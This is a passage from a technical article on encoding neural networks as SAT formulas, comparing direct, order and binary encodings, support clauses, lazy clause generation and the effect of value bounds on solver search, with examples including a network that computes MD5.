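| Running sums: at-most-one pairs for $s_2$ to $s_8$ | 119 | 6,604,500 |

With byte inputs, no computer could store the table for this one neuron. An encoding with running sums can be stored, but it still takes more than eight million clauses. Chen's grid would cut the 6.6 million pairs to about 19,000, but the 1.83 million clauses for the additions would remain. For inputs from 0 to $r$, the additions take $(r+1)(28r+7)$ clauses, so halving the range of the inputs removes about three quarters of them. A network with thousands of such neurons is practical to encode only once most domains have shrunk to a few values.

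Jane Street's MD5 network had reached that point when Alex encoded it this way. According to Jane Street, the formula had 200,000 variables. If it still included all 75,000 nodes left by his simplifications, each node had fewer than three possible values on average. If each node could have taken any of the 256 values of a byte, the formula would have had 19.2 million variables and, with pairwise clauses, about 2.4 billion at-most-one clauses.

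Running sums save clauses only when different inputs lead to the same partial sum. A neuron that packs eight bits into a byte, with weights 1, 2, 4, ..., 128, has a different partial sum for every combination of bits. Its running sums need 4 + 8 + ... + 256 = 508 clauses, about twice as many as the table needs.

The order of the additions also affects the size of the encoding. Savile Row can add the terms in a tree, and at each step its heuristic picks terms with few possible values. Each intermediate node gets only the values that its two inputs can sum to. In an example from Ulrich-Oltean and colleagues, the tree first adds $x_7$ and $10x_5$, where both variables are 0 or 1. The sum can only be 0, 1, 10 or 11, so the node has four values, although its interval contains twelve. For eight bytes, a balanced tree needs almost as many clauses for the additions as a chain, about 1.83 million,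 but it has fewer wide intermediate nodes and only 3.6 million at-most-one pairs.

One can sometimes merge partial sums that lead to the same output. Suppose the eight inputs are bits and the bias is −7, so that the neuron is an AND of eight bits. After the first 0, the output must be 0, so merging all sums that include a 0 leaves two states per step. The whole neuron needs only nine clauses: $y$ implies each of the eight inputs, and the eight inputs together imply $y$. Decision diagrams do this kind of merging systematically, but *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (2020) cites a proof that compiling a single neuron into such a diagram is NP-hard in general.

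SAT encodings of binarized networks, whose values are single bits, already use running sums. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2017) found that translating the arithmetic directly into clauses produced a very large formula, and instead used counters that keep a running sum of each neuron's inputs. The counters have a variable for "the sum so far is at least $p$", which is the order encoding. Even so, a few hundred neurons can produce millions of variables and clauses, as Yang, Tan and colleagues note in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025).

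Their own solver stores each of these neurons as a single constraint, "$y$ is true exactly when at least $k$ of the $n$ inputs are true", instead of translating it into clauses, and infers values directly from that constraint. If $n = 8$ and $k = 6$, six true inputs make the output true, and three false inputs make it false. The solver can also infer inputs from the output. If the output has to be true and two inputs are already false, the other six must be true. If the output has to be false and five inputs are true, the other three must be false. Ordinary proof checkers for SAT solvers can't verify these steps, so Yang and colleagues had to extend the proof format and the checker.

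Lazy clause generation adds the clauses for a constraint only when the search needs them. In *SAT vs CSP*, a retrospective on his earlier work, Walsh (2019) calls this method perhaps the most important line of research to follow from that work, and says that translating everything in advance is impractical except in limited cases.

### Asking for an output

The small network from the introduction is a good size for a complete formula. Its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ range from 0 to 3, and

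$$h_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1), \qquad y = 2h_1 + h_2.$$

Linear bounds limit $y$ to the range from 0 to 6. The five nodes have 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 7 = 23 variables and 50 domain clauses. Each of the three neurons has a table of 16 rows, and each row adds one clause, for a total of 48. Four rows of the table for $y$ would give an output above 6. For example, $h_1 = 3$ and $h_2 = 1$ would give 7. Since $y$ has no variable for 7, the clause for that row is $\lnot[h_1=3] \lor \lnot[h_2=1]$.

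So far the formula describes every run of the network, and it has 16 solutions, one for each input. To require the output to be 6, we add the clause $[y=6]$, which forces that variable to be true because it is the clause's only literal. To require an output of at least 4, we would instead add $[y=4] \lor [y=5] \lor [y=6]$, and to exclude only 0, we would add $\lnot[y=0]$.

If the solver finds a solution, exactly one variable of each input node is true, and these variables give the input. For the output 6 they are $[x_1=3]$ and $[x_2=0]$. Running the network on (3, 0) confirms the answer. This check catches mistakes in the bounds or the encoding that let a wrong input through. To look for another input, we forbid the first with the clause $\lnot[x_1=3] \lor \lnot[x_2=0]$ and run the solver again. It reports that no solution exists.

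Unit propagation from input to output computes the same values as running the network. Once $[x_1=3]$ and $[x_2=0]$ are true, the tables force $h_1 = 3$ and $h_2 = 0$, and then $y = 6$. After fixing all the inputs, the solver therefore never has to guess the value of an inner node.

The tables allow much less propagation from output to input. The clause $[y=6]$ makes the other six values of $y$ false. A row such as "if $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 0$, then $y = 2$" shrinks to $\lnot[h_1=1] \lor \lnot[h_2=0]$, which still has two undetermined literals. The same happens in every other row that gives a wrong output, except the four that started with only two literals. Propagation stops there. If $h_1 = 1$, the output must be between 2 and 5, so no value of $h_2$ is compatible with $h_1 = 1$, but the solver finds this only if it tries $h_1 = 1$ and reaches a contradiction.

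### How much unit propagation misses

The direct encoding is known to have this weakness. In a constraint programming problem, each variable has a finite domain, and constraints limit which values can occur together. A standard way to shrink the domains is to enforce arc consistency, which means repeatedly removing any value that has no compatible value left in another variable's domain, until no more can be removed.

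In *SAT v CSP* (2000), Walsh compared arc consistency with unit propagation on the direct encoding, with constraints written as conflict clauses. He proved that arc consistency removes every value that unit propagation removes, and sometimes more. In his example of the difference, two variables have two values each, and a constraint forbids all four combinations. Arc consistency empties a domain because no value is compatible with any value of the other variable. Unit propagation removes nothing because every clause in the encoding has two literals.

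He also showed that, on the direct encoding, a solver that performs unit propagation after each guess explores exactly as many branches as forward checking, provided the two make equivalent choices. Forward checking is a simple constraint algorithm that removes the values incompatible with the variable it has just set, but does not follow up the consequences of those removals. An algorithm that restores arc consistency after each guess never explores more branches than forward checking and sometimes explores fewer. Unit propagation is weaker on the binary encoding than on the direct encoding.

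For constraints on three or more variables, unit propagation on this encoding corresponds to a version of forward checking that acts on a constraint only when all but one of its variables have a value. For a neuron with eight inputs and one output, unit propagation therefore infers nothing from the conflict clauses until eight of the nine nodes are fixed.

These theorems are about the search procedure that solvers used before clause learning. A modern solver can recover some of what propagation missed by learning from a failed guess, but it has to make the guess first.

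### Support clauses

Gent, in *Arc Consistency in SAT* (2002), closed the gap with a different set of clauses, building on an idea that Kasif had published in 1990. A conflict clause forbids one pair of values. A support clause takes one value of a node and lists all the values of another node that are compatible with it:

$$\lnot[x=v] \lor [y=w_1] \lor \dots \lor [y=w_m].$$

Once the solver has ruled out all of $w_1, \dots, w_m$, unit propagation also rules out $x = v$, which is the step that arc consistency requires. The support encoding has such a clause for every value of each of the two nodes, along with the usual domain clauses.

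Gent's example has three variables $A$, $B$ and $C$, each from 1 to 3, with the impossible requirements $A < B$, $B < C$ and $C < A$. With conflict clauses, no clause has fewer than two literals and propagation never starts. With support clauses, it finds the contradiction without a guess:

1. No value of $B$ is greater than 3, so the support clause for $A = 3$ is just $\lnot[A=3]$. In the same way, $C < A$ rules out $C = 3$.
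2. The only support for $C = 2$ is $A = 3$, which is gone, so $C$ is not 2.
3. No value of $B$ is less than 1, so $C$ is not 1 either. This leaves $C$ without a value.

The at-most-one clauses are no longer optional. For example, if three nodes must all have different values and each can only be 0 or 1, the problem has no solution. Without the at-most-one clauses, however, every node could take both values at once, so each value would have a support and all the support clauses would hold. Gent shows that the at-most-one clauses ensure that a satisfying assignment describes a solution of the original problem, rather than only a set of arc-consistent domains.

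He proves that a solver without clause learning then searches exactly as an algorithm that maintains arc consistency does. He also shows that the support clauses follow from the direct encoding. For $A < B$, the conflict clauses for $B = 2$ are $\lnot[A=2] \lor \lnot[B=2]$ and $\lnot[A=3] \lor \lnot[B=2]$. Combining both with "$A$ is 1, 2 or 3" gives the support clause $[A=1] \lor \lnot[B=2]$. The same kind of step shortened the AND gate's table.

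Gent tested both encodings on random problems with two-variable constraints, using the solver Chaff, which learns clauses. The support encoding needed far fewer guesses, but its longer clauses made it slower than the direct encoding on most of the smaller problems. On larger problems near the point where about half have a solution, the support encoding took 0.90 seconds on average, including the translation, and the direct encoding took 2.29.

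Whether the conflict or support encoding is smaller depends on the constraint. *Proteus* (Hurley, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2013) gives both encodings for nodes that take values from 1 to 3 and must differ. Each "not equal" constraint takes three conflict clauses of two literals or six support clauses of three. By contrast, requiring two bytes to be equal takes 65,280 conflict clauses, one for each unequal pair, but only 512 support clauses. Neurons resemble the equality constraint, since their inputs allow only one output.

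### Support clauses for neurons

Gent considered only constraints between two variables, and expected the formulas for larger constraints to become too big. A neuron with two inputs already involves three nodes. However, one can still add support clauses for each pair of an input and the output. In the small network, $h_1 = 3$ is possible only if $x_1 = 3$, and $x_1 = 1$ only allows $h_1$ to be 0 or 1. There are at most 54 such clauses for the three neurons. With them, unit propagation answers the question that stopped the tables, $y = 6$:

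1. If $h_1$ were 0 or 1, $y$ would be at most 5, so $h_1$ is 2 or 3. An odd $h_2$ would make $y$ odd, so $h_2$ is 0 or 2.
2. Since $h_1$ is at least 2, $x_1$ is 2 or 3 and $x_2$ is 0 or 1.
3. The value $h_2 = 2$ requires $x_1$ to be 0 or 1, so $h_2$ must be 0.
4. With $h_2 = 0$, the value $h_1 = 2$ would give $y = 4$, so $h_1$ is 3.
5. The only supports for $h_1 = 3$ are $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 0$.

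The solver has found the input without guessing. If we ask for the output 5 instead, the solver derives a contradiction from the same clauses, again without guessing, which proves that the network never outputs 5.

Removals also propagate forwards. If we forbid $x_1 = 3$, the support clause for $h_1 = 3$ loses its only support, so $h_1 = 3$ is removed too. The table alone would not remove it, because a row with impossible inputs has no effect on the output. But 6 remains in the domain of $y$ even though it is no longer a possible output, because domains have the same dependency problem as intervals. The pair $h_1 = 2$ and $h_2 = 2$ would also give 6, and the clauses for $y$ don't rule out that pair.

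Support clauses help running sums too. The MD5 network's last neuron combines sixteen equality tests and has a bias of −15, so it outputs 1 only if all sixteen succeed. Suppose each test is a 0–1 node, and $s_{16}$ is their sum. Asking for the output 1 forces $s_{16} = 16$, but the tables for the additions stop there, just as the AND gate's table did. We can add a support clause for each value of each partial sum:

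$$\lnot[s_{k-1}=i] \lor [s_k=i] \lor [s_k=i+1].$$

This takes 135 clauses. With them, $s_{16} = 16$ rules out every value of $s_{15}$ except 15, and the table for the last addition then makes the sixteenth test true. The same two steps repeat for each earlier sum until all sixteen tests are true, which fixes all 16 bytes of the hash before the solver makes its first guess.

Bessiere, Hébrard and Walsh (2003), in *Local Consistencies in SAT*, extended support clauses to constraints of any size. For every choice of $k$ of a constraint's variables, and every combination of their values, a clause lists the ways to complete the combination. For an addition $t = s + x$ and $k = 2$, the clauses include the table rows, such as "if $s = 2$ and $x = 1$, then $t = 3$", and their reverses, such as "if $t = 3$ and $x = 1$, then $s = 2$". For $k = 1$, each completion is a pair of values and needs a helper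 variable. On random problems with three-variable constraints, both versions reduced the solver's backtracking about fivefold compared with conflict clauses, but only $k = 2$ made the solver about five times faster. They attribute this difference to the extra propagation through the helper variables.

Even with support clauses, a SAT solver can fail to remove an impossible value, because it does not track which Boolean variables belong to the same node. Suppose a clause has been reduced to $[z=2] \lor [z=3]$. Then $z$ cannot be 1, but the clause triggers no unit propagation because two of its literals are undetermined. *Stronger unit propagation when solving CSPs with a SAT solver* proposes a modified solver that would rule out the node's other values as soon as all the remaining literals in a clause concern the same node.

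Adding clauses cannot always remove the need to guess. Walsh's retrospective cites a proof that for some constraints, including the requirement that many variables all take different values, any clause encoding on which unit propagation finds every removable value must grow faster than any polynomial. For neurons with large weights, such an encoding would let unit propagation solve the Subset Sum problem, so no program can produce one in polynomial time for every neuron unless P equals NP. Even perfect propagation for each neuron separately would miss contradictions that appear only when several neurons are considered together, as with the three two-valued nodes that must all differ.

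## Order and binary encodings as alternatives

The direct encoding uses one Boolean variable for each value a node can take. The order and binary encodings use fewer. The order encoding has a variable for each statement "the node is at least k", and the binary (or logarithmic) encoding has a variable for each bit of the node's value.

### One node in three encodings

Take a node $h$ with values from 0 to 5. The order encoding has the variables $[h\ge1]$ to $[h\ge5]$. If $h = 3$, the first three are true and the last two are false. Four clauses rule out nonsense such as "at least 4 but not at least 3":

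$$\lnot[h\ge k+1] \lor [h\ge k] \qquad (k = 1, \dots, 4).$$

The binary encoding represents $h$ as $4b_2 + 2b_1 + b_0$. Three bits can also encode 6 and 7, which the clause $\lnot b_2 \lor \lnot b_1$ excludes.

| | Direct | Order | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Domain clauses | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| "At most 3" | $\lnot[h=4]$ and $\lnot[h=5]$ | $\lnot[h\ge4]$; propagation adds $\lnot[h\ge5]$ | $\lnot b_2$ |
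| "Not 2" | $\lnot[h=2]$ | $\lnot[h\ge2] \lor [h\ge3]$; nothing follows yet | $\lnot b_1 \lor b_0$; nothing follows yet |
| Sets of values a partial assignment can describe | 63 | 21 | 18 |

The direct encoding can describe any non-empty set of the six values, while the order encoding can describe only intervals, which are also what interval bound propagation computes. With the order encoding, a solver that derives $h\ne2$ has to keep that fact in a clause until it also derives $h\ge2$, and then $h\ge3$ follows.

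The binary encoding handles "at most 3" well only because 4 is a power of two. "At most 2" fixes $b_2$ but leaves the other two bits open, and "at least 1" fixes no bit at all. *Encoding Linear Constraints into SAT* (Abío, Mayer-Eichberger and Stuckey, 2020) gives an example where propagation fails as a result. Let $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ range from 0 to 2, with $4x_1 + 5x_2 + 6x_3 \le 14$. If all three are at least 1, the sum is at least 15, but unit propagation on the bits finds no contradiction because these lower bounds fix no bits.

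Tighter bounds also help the binary encoding less than the direct and order encodings, which lose a variable for each value removed from a domain. Narrowing a byte to 0–200 still leaves eight bits in the binary encoding and adds five clauses to exclude the values above 200. Gaps in the domain are a bigger problem. A character in Jane Street's puzzle has 28 possible values, so the order encoding uses 27 variables. The binary encoding uses seven bits, plus clauses to exclude the other 100 combinations.

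A program can also use two encodings for the same node. Savile Row, the translation program of Ulrich-Oltean and colleagues, creates direct variables, order variables or both, depending on the constraints in which the node appears. With both, a node with $d$ values needs $2d - 3$ variables, because "equals the maximum" and "at least the maximum" are the same statement and share a variable, and the minimum saves a variable in the same way.

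### The objection to one variable per value

Abío and colleagues leave the direct encoding out of their comparison. Citing a 2009 paper by Tamura and others, they say it needs a huge number of clauses even for the simplest linear constraints. For two bytes with $x + y \le 255$, the direct encoding needs 32,640 conflict clauses, one for each forbidden pair of values. The order encoding needs only 255 clauses, of the form $\lnot[x\ge i] \lor \lnot[y\ge 256-i]$.

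The objection is weaker for neurons, which compute sums instead of merely limiting them. For $s = x + y$ with two bytes, the direct encoding's table has 65,536 rows. The order encoding needs clauses of two kinds,

$$[x\ge i] \land [y\ge j] \to [s\ge i+j], \qquad [x\le i] \land [y\le j] \to [s\le i+j],$$

and there are 131,070 of them, twice as many. It saves on domain clauses, with 509 for $s$ compared with 130,306 in the pairwise direct encoding, but Chen's grid would remove most of that difference.

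The order encoding's main advantage here is propagation. If $s$ is at most 120 and $x$ is at least 100, a clause of the first kind gives $y \le 20$, whereas propagation on the table derives nothing from these two facts. Multiplying by a weight needs no new variables, since $[2h\ge3]$ is the same statement as $[h\ge2]$. The ReLU needs none either, because for $k \ge 1$, $\max(0, z) \ge k$ exactly when $z \ge k$.

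### Diagrams, sorting networks and adders

Abío and colleagues study constraints of the form $a_1x_1 + \dots + a_nx_n \le a_0$ with positive weights. A neuron's weighted sum is an equation, so expressing it takes two such inequalities, one in each direction.

The simplest method is to keep running sums in the order encoding. A decision diagram improves on this by merging running sums that leave the same options open. Their example is

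$$3x_1 + 2x_2 + 5x_3 \le 15, \qquad x_1 \le 4,\; x_2 \le 2,\; x_3 \le 3.$$

After $x_1$ and $x_2$, there are fifteen possible running sums, from 0 to 16. Sums that leave the same maximum for $x_3$ can share a node. With a running sum of 0, $x_3$ may be at most 3, with 2 to 5 at most 2, with 6 to 10 at most 1, and with 11 to 14 it must be 0. A sum of 16 already violates the constraint. Five nodes thus replace fifteen sums. Each node gets a Boolean variable, and each edge gets the clause "if we are at this node and $x_i$ is at least $j$, we go on to that node or a stricter one".

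A sorting network takes a list of bits and moves the ones to the front. If three of eight bits are 1, the sorted list is 11100000, which is the order encoding of 3. The network consists of comparators, each replacing two bits with their OR and AND. For weighted sums, one writes the weights in binary and builds one network for each binary digit. If $s$ of a network's inputs are 1, it must carry $s/2$, rounded down, to the next network. Every second output encodes this carry, because $s/2$ rounded down is at least $k$ exactly when $s$ is at least $2k$.

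Adders work on the binary encoding, as in a processor. A half-adder computes a sum bit and a carry from two bits and needs 7 clauses. A full adder does the same for three bits and needs 14. Adding two bytes takes one half-adder and seven full adders, or 105 clauses. The binary encoding needs fewer clauses, but unit propagation can derive less from it. Suppose that four bits may add up to at most 1, and that a circuit adds them in two pairs. If one bit in each pair is 1, the limit is already broken, but unit propagation derives nothing, because each pair's sum still depends on its other bit.

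A fifth method combines the binary encoding with a decision diagram. It keeps the diagram small by splitting both the variables and the weights into powers of two before building it. In this table, $d$ is the largest value of any variable and $a_{\max}$ is the largest weight. The sizes are growth rates, without constant factors.

| Method | Variables in | Clauses | What unit propagation finds |
|---|---|---|---|
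| Running sums | order | $n\,d\,a_0$ | every impossible value |
| Decision diagram | order | at most $n\,d\,a_0$ | every impossible value |
| Sorting networks | order | $n\,d \log n \log d \log a_{\max}$ | every violation, but not every impossible value |
| Decision diagram on bits | binary | $n^2 \log d \log a_{\max}$ | no guarantee |
| Adders | binary | $n \log d \log a_{\max}$ | no guarantee |

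The same example illustrates the sorting networks' weaker guarantee. If $x_2$ is at least 1, then $x_3$ cannot be 3, since the sum would be at least 17. Unit propagation on the sorting networks does not derive this, but it would find the contradiction once the solver tried $x_3 = 3$.

None of these guarantees fully applies to neurons, because they hold for each of the two inequalities separately. A value can be compatible with each inequality even when no combination that includes it satisfies the equation. For large weights, the hardness of the Subset Sum problem is again an obstacle to an encoding that rules out such values.

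The better methods can also be used with the direct encoding. Eight of the nine sum encodings in Savile Row take value variables as inputs. If $x$ is 1, 2 or 3, for example, the program replaces $2x$ with $2 + 2[x=2] + 4[x=3]$ and shrinks the diagram or network by using the fact that at most one of these two variables is true. The objection therefore applies to tables and conflict clauses rather than to the direct encoding itself. The ninth encoding, a tree of running sums in the order encoding, suits equations because the two inequalities that make up an equation can share its intermediate variables. For an equation with seven 0–1 variables, it adds 10 variables and 53 clauses, compared with 48 and 82 for a similar tree that treats the two inequalities separately.

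### What the experiments found

Abío and colleagues compared 14 methods on more than 5,500 benchmarks. One family, knapsack problems with 15 variables and 20 constraints, let them vary the width of the domains and keep everything else the same. These are average solving times in seconds, where a run that reached the limit of 300 seconds counts as 300:

| Values per variable | 2 | 3 | 5 | 11 | 26 | 101 |
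|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision diagram, order | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 18.9 | 80.6 | 258 |
| Sorting networks, order | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 20.3 | 93.8 | 261 |
| Decision diagram, binary | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 18.6 | 56.3 | 202 |
| Adders, binary | 0.02 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 32.7 | 80.3 | 215 |

With up to five values, the decision diagram in the order encoding was the fastest method. With eleven, the order and binary diagrams were equally fast, and with 26 the binary diagram was 30% faster. The number of values affected speed far more than the encoding did, since going from 5 to 26 values made every method at least 40 times slower.

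No encoding was best on every problem. On sports league scheduling, sorting networks came much closer to the best known solutions within an hour than any other method, and the commercial integer programming solver Gurobi found no solution. But on the knapsack problems, Gurobi's average time never exceeded a tenth of a second. Adders were the smallest encoding but the weakest in most problem families.

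Abío and colleagues expect an integer programming or constraint solver to beat any SAT encoding when a problem has many more linear constraints than clauses. Every neuron in a ReLU network is a linear constraint, but with 0–1 inputs, many neurons are also logic gates that a few clauses describe completely. Their expectation may therefore not apply to networks with such inputs.

### When the choice starts to matter

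For a node that is 0 or 1, the direct, order and binary encodings all use the same single variable, $[h\ge1]$, and no domain clauses. For a node with three possible values, the direct encoding needs three variables and four clauses, while the other two each need two variables and one clause. The domains in Jane Street's MD5 network were probably about this narrow, on average, by the time it reached the solver, so most of the direct encoding's disadvantage was gone.

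It had not disappeared entirely, because a neuron's running sums can be wide even when its inputs are not. The following clause counts are for adding eight inputs with weight 1. They include the domain clauses of the intermediate sums, in pairwise form for the direct encoding. The adders form a balanced tree.

| Values per input | Direct | Order | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 196 | 154 | 105 |
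| 3 | 637 | 427 | 203 |
| 4 | 1,337 | 812 | 203 |
| 8 | 6,727 | 3,472 | 301 |
| 16 | 29,939 | 14,168 | 399 |
| 256 | 8,434,139 | 3,668,168 | 791 |

With two values per input, the largest clause count is less than twice the smallest, and better propagation is well worth the extra clauses. The direct encoding is six to seven times as large as the binary one with four values, and 75 times as large with sixteen. For a network with thousands of neurons, the direct encoding is practical when inputs have up to about four values. Between roughly five and fifteen values, the order encoding or a decision diagram is the safer choice, and beyond about twenty-five, binary is the better choice based on the knapsack times. These thresholds are rough because they depend on the number of inputs and on the weights, and large weights make the running sums wide even for 0–1 inputs.

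### What current solvers do

The XCSP3 competition compares constraint solvers on problems with integer variables. In the 2026 track for finding a solution or proving that none exists, the top three were kat, Picat and Google's OR-Tools, which was entered through the modelling library CPMpy. According to Audemard, Lecoutre and Lonca (2026), in *Proceedings of the XCSP3 Competition 2026*, all three rely on SAT techniques but represent integers differently.

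Picat uses the binary encoding throughout. Its author, Neng-Fa Zhou, acknowledges that the encoding has a reputation for hindering propagation and credits hundreds of optimisations with making it competitive. One version of kat always uses the order encoding, and another chooses between order and binary based on the structure of the constraints, their number of variables and the domain sizes. It keeps value variables for special purposes, such as tables. CoSoCo and Choco, which search directly on domains, finished in the top three of the main optimisation track, along with OR-Tools.

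Ulrich-Oltean and colleagues trained a classifier to choose encodings. It picks one of Savile Row's nine encodings for sums of Boolean variables and one of nine for sums with integers, which gives 81 combinations. They tested it on 614 problems of 49 types and counted every timeout as ten hours. On types of problem missing from the training data, always using the worst combination took 161 times as long as using the best one for each problem. The combination that had done best in training took 25 times as long, Savile Row's default 17 times, and the best version of the classifier 11 times. When the training data included other problems of the same types, the best classifier took 3.7 times as long. A good choice therefore saves a lot of time, but it is hard to make for an unfamiliar kind of problem, such as a hand-built network that computes a hash.

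### Creating variables only when needed

In lazy clause generation, the solver stores each node's domain as ordinary data, and for each constraint it runs a small program, a propagator, that narrows the domains. Whenever a propagator narrows one, it can supply a clause that explains why. For $s = x + y$ with two bytes, suppose the search has reached $x \ge 100$ and $y \ge 50$. The propagator raises the lower limit of $s$ to 150 and gives the explanation

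$$\lnot[x\ge100] \lor \lnot[y\ge50] \lor [s\ge150].$$

This is one of the 131,070 clauses in the full order encoding, and the solver may never use most of the others. When the solver reaches a conflict, it combines such explanations into a learnt clause, as an ordinary SAT solver does.

Solvers can also create the variables lazily. Qayd, another competition entry, has both "equals" and "at least" variables and does this for wide ranges. Tempo does not need a separate Boolean variable for each bound. It packs the node's number and the limit into a single 64-bit word, so any statement such as $h \le 1{,}000{,}000$ is available without preparation. This also permits more general explanations. If $x \le y$ and the current bound is $y \le 7$, the solver can explain $x \le 9$ by $y \le 9$, a weaker condition that applies in more branches of the search.

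OR-Tools, which works this way, was in the top three in all four main tracks. But a lazy solver whose propagator handles a neuron's whole sum at once lacks the variables that a full encoding has for the running sums, so it cannot use them in learnt clauses. Abío and colleagues point out that such auxiliary variables sometimes shrink the search exponentially. After an hour on the sports schedules, plain lazy clause generation was about ten times as far from the best known solutions as sorting networks were.

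They therefore also tested a compromise called lazy decomposition, which starts with propagators and fully encodes only the constraints that matter most during the search. On 500 problems from a 2015 competition for constraints on weighted sums of Boolean variables, its average distance from the best known solution after an hour was 1.69. The average was 3.00 for lazy clause generation alone and 4.67 for the full decision diagrams. Gurobi was closest, at 0.447.

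## Why narrow ranges shorten the search, and when they do not

People compute bounds before encoding a network because narrow ranges make the formula smaller, remove case distinctions by fixing ReLUs as active or inactive, and let unit propagation derive more from each guess. How much these effects shorten the search depends on the encoding, the network and the property being checked.

### The solver may find the bounds itself

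Without bounds, the direct encoding of a large network may not fit in memory, and then the solver cannot start. Bounds can make the formula small enough to fit. Once it fits, removing impossible values helps only if the solver would not have removed them itself.

In the order encoding, it would have. Suppose that $x$ and $y$ range from 0 to 10, but someone skipped the interval pass and gave their sum $s$ the range of two bytes, 0 to 510. One of the clauses for the sum is

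$$[x\le10] \land [y\le10] \to [s\le20],$$

so unit propagation lowers the limit on $s$ to 20 before the first guess. The same happens in every later layer, because these clauses follow the same rule as the interval calculation. An interval pass then saves memory and the time it takes to write out the formula, but it tells the solver nothing new. Only tighter bounds, such as CROWN's, would do that.

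With the direct encoding's tables, propagation rules out none of the 511 values of $s$ before the solver starts guessing. Here the interval pass adds facts that propagation does not derive.

Adders fall in between. With inputs from 0 to 10, unit propagation sets every bit of the sum $s$ above the fifth to zero, so $s$ is at most 31. It fixes fewer bits when numbers can be negative. For $x - y$, which lies between −10 and 10, the leading bits are all copies of the sign bit, but unit propagation fixes none of them. If the circuit then adds 20, the result is always between 10 and 30, so a ReLU applied to it is always on, but unit propagation still doesn't determine the sign bit.

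### Fewer values or fewer cases

A bound can remove many values from a node without deciding its ReLU. For example, narrowing a pre-activation's range from [−50, 90] to [−1, 2] leaves the ReLU undecided. In the nine-neuron network, by contrast, linear bounds removed only 19 of the 95 values of $q_3$, but that was enough to show that its ReLU is always on.

Each fixed ReLU halves the number of phase combinations, but this count overstates the gain because many combinations never occur. In the small network from the introduction, the ReLUs of $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both undecided, but they are never both on. A solver that guesses input values first never has to guess a phase, since unit propagation computes the phases from the inputs.

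Bounds affect an integer programming solver in another way, because the limits $l$ and $u$ appear as coefficients in its constraints. This is partly why Tjeng and colleagues' solving times rose so steeply when they used looser bounds for the same problem.

### What follows from a guess

Take eight XOR gates with outputs $x_1$ to $x_8$, and a neuron that checks whether all of them are 1:

$$y = \max(0,\, x_1 + \dots + x_8 - 7).$$

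We ask for $y = 1$, so the eight outputs must add up to 8. If each has the range 0–1, they must all be 1, and an encoding with support clauses derives this without a guess. Plain interval arithmetic gives an unclamped XOR gate the range 0–2. Eight such ranges allow 1,107 ways to reach a total of 8, such as four 2s and four 0s, although the gates can only produce the one where every output is 1. The total therefore doesn't rule out any value for a single gate.

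A solver with clause learning can recover from this. If it guesses $x_1 = 2$, the gate's inputs must both be 1 and their AND must be 0, which contradicts the AND gate. The solver learns that $x_1$ is never 2, and because this depends on no other guess, it holds for the rest of the search. The missing bound therefore adds one wrong guess per gate, which is little extra work for eight gates. In a network with tens of thousands of such nodes, the solver won't necessarily try these guesses first, so it may search for a long time among combinations that a bound would have excluded.

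### The number of inputs stays the same

A more basic objection to the case for narrow ranges is that they don't shrink the search space. The input determines the value of every node, so before anyone adds a requirement on the output, the formula describes exactly one run for each allowed input. Ten input bytes allow $2^{80}$ inputs whether the formula has a million variables or fifty thousand. With either formula, the solver could guess the 80 input bits and let unit propagation compute the rest.

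Bounds can help the solver reach contradictions early, when each one rejects many inputs. Suppose, for simplicity, that the solver guesses only input bits. A contradiction after $d$ bits rejects $2^{80-d}$ inputs. If the answer is "no" and no contradiction appears before the $d$-th bit, the solver needs at least $2^d$ contradictions to cover all the inputs.

Unit propagation can sometimes rule out every input without guessing. For example, suppose a network has 80 input bits, where one node counts the ones among the first 40 and another adds the ones among the last 40 to get a total. If we require the first count to be at most 10 and the total to be at least 60, unit propagation in the order encoding derives that the total is at most 10 + 40 = 50. This contradicts the required total, so all $2^{80}$ inputs are rejected.

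For other functions, even exact ranges do not shorten the search. Suppose two chains of XOR gates combine the same 80 bits in different orders, and the solver must find an input on which their outputs differ. No such input exists. Every node has the exact range 0–1, and each chain's output can still be 0 or 1 until every input bit is fixed. A search that guesses input bits and relies on ranges would therefore have to go through all $2^{80}$ inputs. Clause learning would help if the chains used the same order, because the solver could prove their partial results equal one gate at a time. It helps less when the orders are scrambled, because few partial results match.

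Linear algebra settles the question at once, because XOR gates are linear equations modulo 2 and adding up the equations of both chains shows that the outputs are equal. CryptoMiniSat, a SAT solver with special support for XORs, does this by Gauss-Jordan elimination. Cryptographic hash functions mix XORs with additions and other operations, so neither method makes much progress on them, which is a likely reason the search on the MD5 network stalled.

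Where ranges work, they can cover many cases with one calculation. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who flips a bit in the memory that stores a network's weights. If a 4-bit weight is −1, flipping one bit can turn it into 7, −5, −3 or −2. Instead of analysing four altered networks, the paper's tool gives the weight an interval that covers the altered values and computes linear bounds once. This was up to 30 times faster than treating each flip separately. An interval from −5 to 7 also contains values that no flip produces, so the tool can split it into smaller intervals. It calls an integer programming solver only if the bounds are inconclusive.

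### Turning the techniques off one by one

Henzinger and colleagues ran the experiment that best separates the effect of fewer values from that of fewer cases. The digit classifier they describe has 784 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and 10 outputs. Each neuron divides its weighted sum by a power of two, rounds down and clips the result. With six bits, the clipped values run from 0 to 63. Clipping from above keeps every neuron's interval within 64 values at any depth, which is one reason they chose plain intervals over linear bounds.

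Clipping adds a second case distinction to the ReLU. Let $x$ be the rounded sum, with limits $l$ and $u$, and let $m = 63$ be the largest output. The activation $\max(0, \min(m, x))$ then simplifies as follows:

| Limits of $x$ | Activation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $u \le 0$ | 0 | −40 to −3 |
| $l \ge m$ | $m$ | 70 to 90 |
| $l \ge 0$ and $u \le m$ | $x$ | 5 to 50 |
| $l < 0 < u \le m$ | $\max(0, x)$ | −10 to 40 |
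| $0 \le l < m < u$ | $\min(m, x)$ | 12 to 80 |
| $l < 0$ and $u > m$ | $\max(0, \min(m, x))$ | −10 to 80 |

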